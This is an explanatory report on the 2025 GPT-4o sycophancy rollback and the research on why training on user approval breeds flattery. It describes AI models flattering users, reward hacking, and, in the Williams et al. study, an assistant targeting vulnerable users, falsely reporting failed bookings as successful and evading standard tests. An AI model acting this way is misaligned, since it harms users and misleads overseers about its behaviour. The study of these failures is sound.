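Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, finds the mistake easy to understand. He estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before a release, and nearly all of them looked strong. Models often seem slightly strange to testers, who can find it hard to tell what is wrong or whether they are imagining it. Researchers build their careers on improving measurable scores, so they tend to trust a score over a gut feeling. Having so many scores can also lead them to believe that nothing important is missing.

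Others thought the testers' doubts should have been enough to stop the launch. In *OpenAI overrode concerns of expert testers to release sycophantic GPT-4o*, Franzen (2025) asked "why even have expert testers" if the company gives the crowd's opinion more weight than theirs. He put the question to Altman, who had not replied by publication. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, proposed giving the testers a veto, so that if a model feels wrong to them and nobody knows why, the company has to find out before launching it.

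This goes further than Lambert's defence allows, but it fits the case better. A tester's vague feeling is a good reason to spend a few more days reading the model's answers, even if it is a poor reason to abandon months of work. Neither account mentions a deadline that would have prevented this. OpenAI later conceded that it had not treated personality as a reason to stop a launch, so the testers also had little formal power.

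Georgetown Law suggests a deeper cause. In the year before the update, OpenAI had dissolved one of its safety teams and many safety researchers had left. On 10 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had substantially reduced the time and resources it devoted to safety testing. More staff might have finished a sycophancy test sooner, since work on one had already begun. But the connection is circumstantial, and the people assigned to notice such problems noticed this one before the decision to release the update.

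It is also unclear why the A/B tests went so well. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, had offered an explanation before OpenAI published anything. She compared the update to New Coke, the 1985 recipe that beat the original in taste tests but then drew an outcry from customers. "More flattering answers probably win a side-by-side," she wrote, but people come to hate flattery when it is everywhere. Another possibility is that the people who complained were not typical of those in the tests. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's "most vocal users" hated HH. The ratings HH received after its release could help explain the discrepancy, but OpenAI did not include them in either of its posts.

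### Three explanations compared

OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, late on 29 April. The company attributed the fault to training, saying it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. As a result, it said, the model drifted towards answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". The post does not discuss the A/B tests or the expert testers, so a reader could easily conclude that nobody at OpenAI had anticipated the problem.

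The post of 2 May also described how the update was released and gave a more complicated cause. The company's early assessment was that several changes, including fresher data and new ways of using memory and user feedback, had each looked beneficial but had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, which probably made the sycophancy worse.

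Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a single, simpler cause. They report that the teams in the war room examined what had gone into HH and found that the training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. That is close to OpenAI's first explanation. Joanne Jang, then head of model behaviour, similarly told Reddit users that week that OpenAI had not "bake[d] in enough nuance" in how it used such feedback.

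User approval is a cause in all three explanations, but they differ over whether it was the main cause or one of several. OpenAI could test this by retraining the update without the thumbs signal and comparing the results. It reported no such experiment on 2 May and called its own assessment early. The newspaper's version may reflect what staff concluded later, or may simplify what they found at the time.

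The newspaper and OpenAI's second post both report that HH did well in the A/B tests, that some testers were uneasy, that OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and that the company based its decision to release on the A/B results. The newspaper adds that users returned more often with HH, whereas OpenAI said only that users seemed to like it.

OpenAI's account and the newspaper's disagree more seriously about what the testers knew. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. According to the newspaper's sources, the team had identified the excessive validation and even had a Slack channel for discussing it.

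Both versions could be literally true. OpenAI also acknowledged that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and it may have counted the channel as part of that discussion and not as part of testing. In that case, "slightly off" is a very mild summary of what the team had noticed. The newspaper relied on what a few employees remembered months later, and it didn't report exactly when the channel opened. The channel's messages would settle the matter, but neither OpenAI nor the newspaper has published them.

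How one judges the decision to release the update depends on how much the testers understood. If they had only a vague feeling, OpenAI's main failure was lacking a test for flattery. If they had correctly identified the fault, the company already had the information it needed, and a test would mostly have put it in a form managers were used to trusting.

### The version that came back

The rollback restored the late March version, which staff called GG and which also seems to have been sycophantic. OpenAI described its behaviour as "more balanced", and compared with HH it presumably was. But Altman had complained about "the last couple" of updates, which would include GG, the update before HH. Hill and Valentino-DeVries interpret his words this way and count GG among the sycophantic versions. Users' complaints from before 24 April support this reading, because they must have been about GG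 or an older version.

OpenAI kept GG because the March update had improved the model's mathematics, science and coding, and reverting to an earlier version would have lost those gains. To keep them without the flattery, the company would have had to train a new version.

The company did not explain any of this to users. In its two posts, it presented the earlier version as the remedy without mentioning that people had complained about that version too. Neither post includes a measurement of how sycophantic GG or HH was.

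On 29 April OpenAI wrote in its release notes that it was working on further improvements. But the only other change to GPT-4o listed before GPT-5 replaced it in August is an adjustment to the instructions for generating images. OpenAI may have made unlisted changes, particularly to the system prompt. If the notes are complete, a model that was too sycophantic by Altman's own account remained the default for more than three months after the rollback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe ChatGPT as a "yes-man echo chamber" for some people throughout that spring and summer, with severe consequences for a few.

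### How critics received the explanations

OpenAI's first explanation disappointed people who followed the company closely. Willison called it "relatively thin" and found it more notable that OpenAI had put a post about a personality bug on its news site at all. Mowshowitz called it "paper thin" and wrote that it contained little that people didn't already know. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user objected that the explanation "sidesteps the core concern" and suspected that OpenAI had trained the model to flatter people so that they would talk to it for longer.

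According to Lambert, many respected people in AI shared the suspicion that the change was deliberate, but he thinks they were mistaken. He had talked to leading people who train models' behaviour at several laboratories, and he reports that keeping users hooked "isn't remotely on their radar". That is useful evidence about the trainers' intentions, but not about those of the people who choose between finished candidates. The newspaper's later finding that HH stood out partly because users returned more often makes the forum user's suspicion more plausible. It still doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI wanted flattery, because a company that prefers whichever version brings people back can select for flattery without meaning to.

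The second explanation won over some of the critics. Willison (2025) was delighted with it and compared it to a good postmortem of a service outage. In his view, the biggest mistake was to let automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. OpenAI also responded to the complaint about secrecy, admitting that its release notes had contained too little information. It said it had not actively announced the update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle, although Altman had announced it on X without explaining what had changed. OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates in future and to treat personality problems as grounds for stopping a launch.

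Mowshowitz was grateful for the detail but less satisfied. He thought OpenAI's account of the release decision showed a process close to "a five alarm fire", because the company had skipped a fairly easy test for a likely failure and then disregarded the experts who sensed that something was wrong. He expected other faults to get through in the same way, since OpenAI tested for particular problems it had thought of and not for worrying behaviour in general. John Pressman, another commentator, thought even the second post gave too little detail for an outsider to tell a simple deployment mistake from something much worse.

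In July 2025, Georgetown Law was still asking who had authorised the release, how the update had scored on OpenAI's internal tests and what score it had needed. The newspaper's investigation partly answered these questions in November by identifying Turley as the person overseeing the update and describing the conflict between the metrics and the testers' views. It did not report who made the final decision or any of the scores.

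## Why does training on user approval produce flattery?

OpenAI and the New York Times both trace the April 2025 update at least partly to user approval. Training on approval usually has three steps: people judge answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and reinforcement learning makes the assistant more likely to write answers that the second model scores highly. If people judge agreeable answers a little too favourably, the second model learns that bias and reinforcement learning can increase it.

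### From a click to a habit

In the classic version, a developer shows people two answers to the same prompt and asks which is better. After collecting many thousands of these choices, the developer trains a reward model (also called a preference model), which gives any answer a single number, its reward. Nobody tells the reward model what makes an answer good. Its numbers only have to fit the choices people made, according to this formula:

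P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

P(A preferred to B) is the probability that a person chooses answer A over answer B, and r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers. The symbol σ (sigma) stands for the logistic function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), where e is about 2.718. It turns a difference in reward into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the rewards until the formula assigns high probabilities to the choices people made.

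The reward formula doesn't account for why a person prefers an answer, so an answer chosen because it compliments the reader gains reward in the same way as one chosen because it is correct.

When users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down in ChatGPT, they rate one answer without comparing it to another. A company can still train a model to predict how likely an answer is to get a thumbs-up, then use that prediction as a reward. OpenAI did not explain how it turned the clicks into scores for the April update.

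In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback), Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out how the third step affects agreement. In their idealised version, training multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β (beta) measures how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. The training also restrains the model from straying too far from its starting point, and a larger β means a weaker restraint.

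Training can turn a mild preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of the time people prefer an answer that agrees with them to one that corrects them, and that the model initially gives each answer half the time. After training, the model agrees 60% of the time if β is 1 and 88% if β is 5.

Real training only approximates this ideal, and it can't reward answers the model never writes. Shapira and colleagues point out that a model that almost always corrects a particular mistake will hardly change, because it produces too few answers that agree with the mistake for training to reinforce.

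### When a second signal outweighs the first

OpenAI combines several reward signals, so the outcome also depends on their weights. Suppose a user asks ChatGPT about a weak business plan, and the model writes two answers. The frank answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on predicted thumbs-up, while the flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If w is the weight of the thumbs signal, each answer's total is (1 − w) × main reward + w × predicted thumbs-up.

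| Weight of thumbs signal (w) | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 1/3 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

When the thumbs signal has a weight of 0.3, the frank answer scores higher, 0.71 to 0.69, so training makes frankness more likely. Raising the weight to 0.4 puts the flattering answer ahead, 0.72 to 0.68, so training makes flattery more likely instead. The order flips at a weight of one third. The main reward favors the frank answer by 0.2 in every row, but that lead counts for less of the total as the thumbs signal's weight grows.

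OpenAI said the changes in the April update "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal". The natural reading is that this signal made up a smaller share of the total reward, which could have been enough to increase flattery even if the signal detected flattery as well as before.

The example can also show how changes that look harmless alone might together produce flattery, as OpenAI suggested in its early assessment. Suppose two teams each add a signal that follows user approval, with a weight of 0.2. When either change is tested alone, the frank answer still scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. When both are put into one model, approval has a weight of 0.4 and the flattering answer wins. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the real update crossed a threshold like this, because the company has published neither the weights nor the scores.

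Georgetown Law describes the thumbs signal as a case of reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in its reward to score well without doing the intended task. The term fits if the task is to help users. But if users do give more thumbs-up to flattery, a reward model that predicts this is accurate, and the problem is what the developer trained it to predict.

### Do people approve of agreement?

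The first detailed evidence came from Anthropic, which had released a large set of human choices between pairs of answers. For *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare the answers in 15,000 of these pairs on 23 features, such as whether one was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted a statistical model to predict people's choices from these features. It predicted 71.3% of choices correctly on pairs not used to fit it, about as often as a preference model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

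Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people chose. Truthfulness also helped. The effects were small, with no single feature changing an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. But a small effect in the data can grow during training, as the invented example with β shows.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2, released in 2023. They collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote or generated several replies to a user who believed each one. The preference model scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, the model favored the agreeing reply much less often, but still did so 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Crowd-workers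 also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

This test was deliberately severe. The researchers generated 4,096 agreeing replies to each misconception and kept the one that a preference model scored highest, and the crowd-workers were not allowed to look anything up. An ordinary sycophantic answer would be less convincing. But reinforcement learning also searches for answers that score well, so it may find some of the convincing ones.

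A more recent analysis suggests that the human preference for agreement is weaker. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) examined three collections of human choices. They judged whether the user's claim deserved agreement, because agreeing is often right and a count of agreeable answers doesn't separate those cases from flattery. In the Anthropic data, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a collection of choices by people in five countries.

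Much of the gap came from cases where the user was right. When users made valid factual claims, for instance, the gap was over 14 points in both the Anthropic and the Chatbot Arena data. The datasets differed more when the user was wrong. On mistaken claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

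So people do not simply like flattery, and who does the rating matters a great deal. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that even well-deserved agreement could cause trouble. If most of the users in a dataset are right, agreement and high reward go together, and a model may learn the general rule that agreement is rewarded.

### What people rate and what happens afterwards

Approval can also be a poor guide because people give it immediately, while the effects of an answer may take days to appear. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem using quarrels, which people often ask chatbots for advice about.

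In the first experiment, 804 people each imagined themselves in one of four disputes taken from a Reddit forum where readers judge who is in the wrong. The readers had blamed the person who posted, but GPT-4o had not. Participants read either GPT-4o's reassuring reply or a version rewritten to say they were in the wrong. In the second experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The model had hidden instructions to treat the person's actions as either reasonable and justified or unreasonable and unjustified.

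People who got the agreeing version were more convinced that they had been right, by 62% in the first experiment and 25% in the second. They were also less willing to apologise or put things right, by 28% and 10%. Yet they rated the agreeing answers 9% higher in quality in both experiments, trusted the model 6 to 9% more, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for such questions. Many described it as objective or fair, at about the same rate as people who talked with the critical version.

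If a company had used those quality ratings as a reward, it would have trained the model towards answers that left people less willing to make peace. Ratings taken at the end of a chat could not have shown whether a user later failed to apologize to someone.

The size of these effects is harder to interpret than their direction. Both experiments compared an answer that agreed with people to one that told them they were wrong, and neither included a neutral answer. Some of the 9% may therefore reflect a dislike of criticism rather than a liking for flattery. In the second experiment, the instructions also fixed the verdict before anyone had described the quarrel, so the critical answer could be unfair. The comparison is still realistic for training, because a reward model often ranks an answer that agrees against one that objects.

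Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published the final version in *Science* under the same title, with three experiments and 2,405 participants. They also found that 11 AI models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people who had answered similar requests for advice did.

### When the rater is the user

A thumbs-up in ChatGPT comes from the person who asked the question. Paid raters usually judge answers to someone else's question, so any flattery in the answer isn't directed at them. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that a model will become more sycophantic when the same people write the prompts and rate the answers. One reason is that a user who believes something false will tend to prefer an answer that agrees with it, while a different rater may know better. The researchers did not test this conjecture, but if it is right, thumbs from users are a riskier signal than the judgements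 of hired raters.

A model can also infer something about the person who will rate it from the user's own messages. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) investigated what a model might do with this information. The researchers had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe, talk with simulated users. Another language model played the users and gave each thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round, the researchers trained the assistant on the feedback and started again.

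When every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, the assistant learned it within a few rounds. It encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal. In another setting, a booking tool failed but users didn't see the error, and the assistant learned to say the booking had succeeded.

The researchers then made the therapy-like conversations more realistic by letting only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement. The assistant learned to recognise those users from the descriptions supplied with the conversations, and it encouraged them while giving everyone else sensible advice. In the main experiment, the descriptions of the 2% hinted that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot, but the result held without such hints.

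Standard tests missed the problem. On two published tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language, the model that had learned to single out 2% of users scored about the same as before its training. An evaluation that averages over typical conversations is unlikely to catch behaviour that affects so few users.

Williams and colleagues built the bad incentive into their simulated users, so the experiment can't show how often real people would reward such answers. It does show that when some users do, ordinary training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings is enough for a model to learn to identify them. Most of the complaints in April 2025 concerned a cruder fault, flattery that almost anyone could provoke. Praise for a user who had stopped taking medication would be closer to the behavior in the experiment, but nobody has shown that GPT-4o had learned to pick out such users.

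### How much does preference training add?

Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favour agreement. For each factual question, in which the user suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers got the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions.

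This gap predicted how selecting for high reward changed the answers. The researchers had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers led to more agreement on questions where the reward favoured agreement, and to more corrections on the rest. The same training can therefore make a model more honest on most questions and more sycophantic on a large minority.

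Thumbs-down clicks help training favour honest answers. OpenAI wrote that a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong", and it may catch an invented fact or broken code that other signals miss. Strong disapproval can also outweigh more frequent mild approval. Suppose people choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 5% of the time in the tenth, where the agreement is absurd. In the preference formula, 55% corresponds to a reward difference of 0.2 in favour of agreement, and 5% to a difference of 2.9 against it. The average difference is therefore against agreement, even though people slightly preferred it in most pairs.

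Preference training can also make a model more sycophantic when the training data doesn't record anyone's approval. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied OLMo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data and intermediate versions. The test used 1,000 factual questions that the model had answered correctly. The user then objected in one of 11 ways, such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". OLMo 3 gave up its correct answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% of the time after the preference stage.

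That stage used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward model. For about half the pairs, OLMo's developers took the chosen answer from a large model and the rejected one from a small model. The large model happened to give in to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one. Blank and colleagues found almost no conversations in the data where a user disputes a fact, and none where the model wrongly gives in. Yet when they swapped the labels on these pairs, making the small model's answers the chosen ones, the trained model gave in only 0.6% of the time.

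The trait seems to have passed through thousands of answers that looked harmless but each contained a trace of the model that wrote it. A company might find no flattering answers in its preference data and still train a sycophantic model.

However, there is good evidence that much sycophancy is present before preference training begins. Sharma and colleagues found some in Claude 2 at the start of its reinforcement learning. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models at different stages of training for three kinds of sycophancy: giving up correct answers, echoing opinions, and reassuring people who ask for advice. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

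One of these models was the same version of OLMo 3 that Blank and colleagues studied. In the test of giving up correct answers, Yang and colleagues found that the preference stage raised its score from 60.5% to 63.8%, a far smaller change than the rise from 12% to 32% that Blank and colleagues found. This is most likely because the objections differed. Blank and colleagues' users only insisted, while Yang and colleagues' users also gave reasons and cited sources. The model already gave way to those arguments most of the time before the preference stage, so its score had less room to rise.

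Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) offer a more general explanation in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*: researchers have been measuring two behaviours under one name. They tested 13 versions of open models from five families. When the prompt included a wrong claim alongside the question, even base models shifted towards it, and they shifted further when the claim was attributed to a professor than to an unreliable stranger. But when the user replied to the model's answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their answers. Every post-trained model gave in more often than its base model.

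In the Tülu 3 family, the model gave in most often right after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training made it give in less. In the OLMo 2 family, the model gave in more after each training stage. The effect of preference training on this kind of sycophancy therefore depends on the data and the method.

None of this fully rules out approval as a cause. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that larger models, which had themselves been through preference training, wrote much of the fine-tuning data for the models they studied. The smaller models could have learned a habit from that data that raters had once rewarded in the larger ones, much as ChatGPT's goblins spread through answers reused for fine-tuning.

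The open models also don't explain why users in April 2025 found one version of GPT-4o more flattering than the last. They show where a model's sycophancy first comes from, but anything both versions inherited from earlier training stages can't account for the difference between them. The new thumbs signal could, and so could other changes OpenAI made to the update's training.

One of those changes concerned memory. OpenAI said it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues have since tested something similar on 14 models without retraining them. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question raised the rate at which the models agreed when they shouldn't by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini and almost zero for Claude 4.6 Opus.

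### Correcting the reward

If a reward favours agreement too much, a developer can subtract a penalty for it. In the invented example with a thumbs weight of 0.4, taking 0.05 off the flattering answer would put the frank one ahead again, 0.68 to 0.67. Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest penalty that stops training from making a model more sycophantic than it was before. They proved that it changes the trained model less than any other correction that achieves this, but they didn't train a model with it. They report that Papadatos and Freedman tried a simpler penalty in 2024 and found that it reduced sycophancy when a program picked the highest-scoring of several answers.

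Flattery is difficult to penalise because it is difficult to detect. A penalty for agreeing with the user should apply only when the user is wrong, or the model will learn to contradict people who are right. An answer can also flatter by leaving things out, which is harder to detect. Training then tends to produce whatever kinds of flattery go undetected.

Sharma and colleagues tried a simpler correction. Before using Claude 2's preference model to score an answer, they inserted a short exchange in which the user requests truthful replies and the assistant agrees to give them. Picking the best of several answers by these new scores gave less sycophantic results, but the method still fell well short of an ideal scorer that always ranks truthful answers highest.

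A developer could also have an AI model, instead of people, rate answers by written rules. Shapira and colleagues think their results support this, since the bias they describe comes from human preferences. But the rules can reintroduce the bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write scoring rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

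They then trained a small model on rules for 20 such values, and again on rules for the opposite of each value. After ten steps, the rates of inappropriate agreement differed by only 0.3 points. After 1,000 steps, the models trained on the agreeable values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposites. The researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to cause sycophancy, and 20 values chosen at random had effects in both directions. AI judges are therefore not inherently worse than people, but someone has to check what behavior their rules reward.

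Cleaning the training data has had mixed results. Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 suspicious examples and barely reduced the caving in, presumably because the trait was spread thinly across the data. Swapping the labels worked almost completely, but it means training a model to prefer the answers of a much weaker one. Choosing answers from a varied pool of models was more practical, and caving in increased less than half as much as it had with the full data.

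Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into the training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Even when these examples made up three-quarters of the data, the harmful encouragement persisted, while the model's scores on standard tests improved. Filtering out harmful conversations with another AI model before training worked better, but not reliably. In the booking task, filtering stopped the assistant from lying about failed bookings, but the assistant learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

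Bhattacharjee and colleagues would start earlier, by recruiting more representative raters and balancing the data so that raters' preference for agreement isn't concentrated in cases where users need correcting. The small gap in Community Alignment suggests that this could help, but they haven't tested this by training a model.

With its first explanation, OpenAI announced that it would change how it collects feedback and give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This would help with flattery that people tire of, since they would eventually rate it lower. It would do less for the people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, who had no reason to suspect that the advice had made them less willing to apologise. OpenAI also promised to refine its training to steer models explicitly away from sycophancy. Three months later, in July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that the company had published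 no technical details of its fixes.

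## Why did GPT-5 seem cold in August 2025?

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. *Introducing GPT‑5* (OpenAI, 2025) described the model as "less effusively agreeable" than GPT-4o, with fewer unnecessary emojis. Talking with it was supposed to feel like chatting with a helpful friend who had PhD-level intelligence. GPT-5 became the default for all signed-in users, at a time when about 700 million people used ChatGPT each week.

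When ChatGPT users got GPT-5, they lost access in ChatGPT to GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4.5 and several other models. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) quoted OpenAI's notice and pointed out that there was no transition period. If someone reopened an old conversation with GPT-4o, GPT-5 continued it. Developers could still use the older models through the API.

Complaints filled Reddit almost immediately. Users found GPT-5 colder and harsher than GPT-4o, and more like an "overworked secretary" than a friend (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*). When OpenAI staff took questions on Reddit the next day, one user wrote that "GPT-5 is wearing the skin of my dead friend" (TechRadar, *'We hear you'*). Willison quoted another user who had relied on GPT-4o for creative work and roleplay and could no longer work in the same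 way.

People were angry about more than GPT-5's tone. The model had a technical fault on its first day, subscribers complained of tighter limits, and many people had lost a model they had deliberately chosen. Only some of these problems could make a chatbot seem cold, but the others could make users less forgiving of it.

### Training against flattery

In April, OpenAI had tried to restrain GPT-4o's flattery with a new system prompt. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report published with the model, explains that the company changed the training for GPT-5. It scored the model's answers for sycophancy in conversations resembling real use and used the scores as a reward signal. It also added examples that would normally lead a model to agree too much, and trained GPT-5 not to.

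OpenAI then compared the models on a fixed set of messages chosen to draw out sycophantic answers. GPT-4o scored 0.145, where lower is better. GPT-5's fast model, which handles most conversations, scored 0.052, and its slower reasoning model scored 0.040. One sentence in the system card swaps the first two scores, but the table below it and the launch announcement match the order given here. In the announcement, OpenAI presented the change as a fall in sycophantic replies from 14.5% to less than 6%.

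The 14.5% is how often GPT-4o flattered people in response to messages meant to provoke flattery, so it can't be read as the rate for ordinary answers. It is still useful because OpenAI's posts about the rollback had given no figure for the restored version, which was probably the GPT-4o tested here.

OpenAI also measured sycophancy in live use. In a random sample of answers from early A/B tests, it found that sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. The company called these results preliminary and did not say how common sycophancy had been with GPT-4o.

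One reason for caution is that OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do well on a sycophancy score but did not explain how that score differed from the ones it used for testing. If they were similar, the model could have learned to avoid only the kinds of flattery that the scorer recognised. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on LessWrong, raises a similar worry. It accepts that subtle flattery is much better than blatant flattery, but predicts that penalising one bad behaviour at a time will eventually teach models to hide it.

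Less flattery would probably make a model seem cold, because much of what people enjoyed in GPT-4o, such as compliments, reassurance and enthusiasm, looked like flattery. Training that penalizes unearned praise may well reduce earned praise too. OpenAI conceded in its announcement that reducing sycophancy can lower user satisfaction. It said it had made "other measurable gains" at the same time, but it didn't publish satisfaction figures or any measure of warmth.

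Some of the changes that made GPT-5 seem cold, such as removing emojis, had nothing to do with honesty. OpenAI described the model's default style as "clear, neutral, and adaptable" and offered a "warm and laid-back" alternative called Listener, which users had to find in the settings.

OpenAI was also changing how ChatGPT handled personal questions. In a post the week before the launch, which Willison quoted, OpenAI said that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. It also said that ChatGPT should help people think through whether to break up with a boyfriend, not decide for them. This behaviour was due "soon", so it may not have been in place on 7 August. If it was, people used to getting a verdict and some comfort would have received questions and a list of pros and cons.

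### A comparison without names

Surge AI, a company that sells human ratings and training data to AI developers, tested the difference in tone at its own expense. It had 490 paid evaluators hold 850 conversations, which included sensitive life advice, venting and casual chat. Each evaluator received answers from both GPT-4o and GPT-5 without knowing which models they were. Surge AI used the chat versions of both models through the API, so ChatGPT's router could not affect the results.

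The evaluators found GPT-4o more casual and often more emotionally intelligent, and GPT-5 more professional. They flagged more than half of each model's answers for sounding robotic, but GPT-5 did worse. One evaluator who wanted to vent got a bulleted list of solutions from GPT-5, followed by a question that made it feel like an "automated response and reply robot".

The same evaluators flagged sycophancy in 9% of GPT-4o's answers and 2% of GPT-5's. This drop of more than three-quarters is close to what OpenAI had reported from live use, and the evaluators had no stake in OpenAI's scoring method. One evaluator complained of going on many dates without success. GPT-4o replied that "you're worthy of love, just as you are", while GPT-5 suggested asking trusted friends for feedback. The evaluator much preferred GPT-5's answer because it was practical and didn't assume that the subject was painful.

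Overall, evaluators preferred GPT-4o in 48% of conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, and called the rest a tie. Surge AI's conclusion calls this a clear preference, which is too strong. With 850 conversations, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in eight even if people had no preference on average. Despite its reputation for coldness, GPT-5 had the advantage of asking more follow-up questions. GPT-4o's lack of follow-up questions made some evaluators feel that it was trying to get rid of them. However, GPT-5's tended to be formulaic, usually offering to draft or outline something.

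Surge AI gives no dates for the conversations. It tested a version of GPT-5 that OpenAI updates along with ChatGPT, so some or all of the evaluators may have used the warmer model released in mid-August. In that case, the test understates how cold the original seemed.

Even so, tone alone doesn't easily explain the scale of the protest, given that Surge AI's evaluators were almost evenly split. They were comparing two unlabelled models they had no history with, while the people on Reddit had lost a model that some of them had talked with for months. What that loss meant to them is a separate question from how GPT-5 wrote.

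### The broken router

GPT-5 in ChatGPT was a group of models with a router. The router chose between the fast model and the reasoning model based on the type of conversation, how hard the question was, whether it needed tools such as web search, and any explicit request to "think hard". OpenAI continuously trained the router on signals from real use, including how often people switched models and which responses they preferred. When users reached their limits, ChatGPT switched them to a smaller "mini" model, as it had already done with free users of GPT-4o.

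The router failed on launch day. In a post on X on 8 August, which Willison (2025) reproduced, Altman wrote that the "autoswitcher" had been out of action for "a chunk of the day" and that GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" as a result. He said the model would seem smarter from then on, and that OpenAI was also adjusting when the router switched between models. He didn't say which model had handled messages during the failure, but most likely the fast model received hard questions that needed the reasoning one.

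The router failure would explain stupid answers much better than cold ones. OpenAI lists the fast model as GPT-4o's successor, so it would probably have handled most friendly chat even if the router had worked perfectly. The complaints about tone also outlasted the fault by days, and Surge AI's evaluators found GPT-5 more robotic without any router involved. But the failure did make a bad first impression, because people who had just lost their preferred model were told the replacement was smarter, and it often wasn't on the day they tried it.

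Even when the router worked, it caused trouble because users could no longer predict which model would answer. *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) quotes Anand Chowdhary, cofounder of the software company FirstQuadrant, who said that routing "feels like magic" when it succeeds and broken when it doesn't. The article also quotes Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, who suspected that the router sometimes split one query between models and joined their answers, leaving small contradictions, though he could not confirm this. Without any splitting, the manner of the replies can still change in the middle of a conversation if the router sends one message to the fast model and the next to the reasoning model.

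### Shorter answers, limits and lost choices

TechCentral.ie reported that many users said GPT-5's answers were shorter and less engaging than GPT-4o's, even to simple questions. A brief reply can seem curt to someone used to several paragraphs with a compliment at the top. This plausibly explains part of the coldness, but the evidence is mostly users' impressions. OpenAI's statement that GPT-5 could do better than o3 with 50 to 80% less text has little bearing on how GPT-5 chatted compared with GPT-4o, because it refers to the reasoning model working on hard problems.

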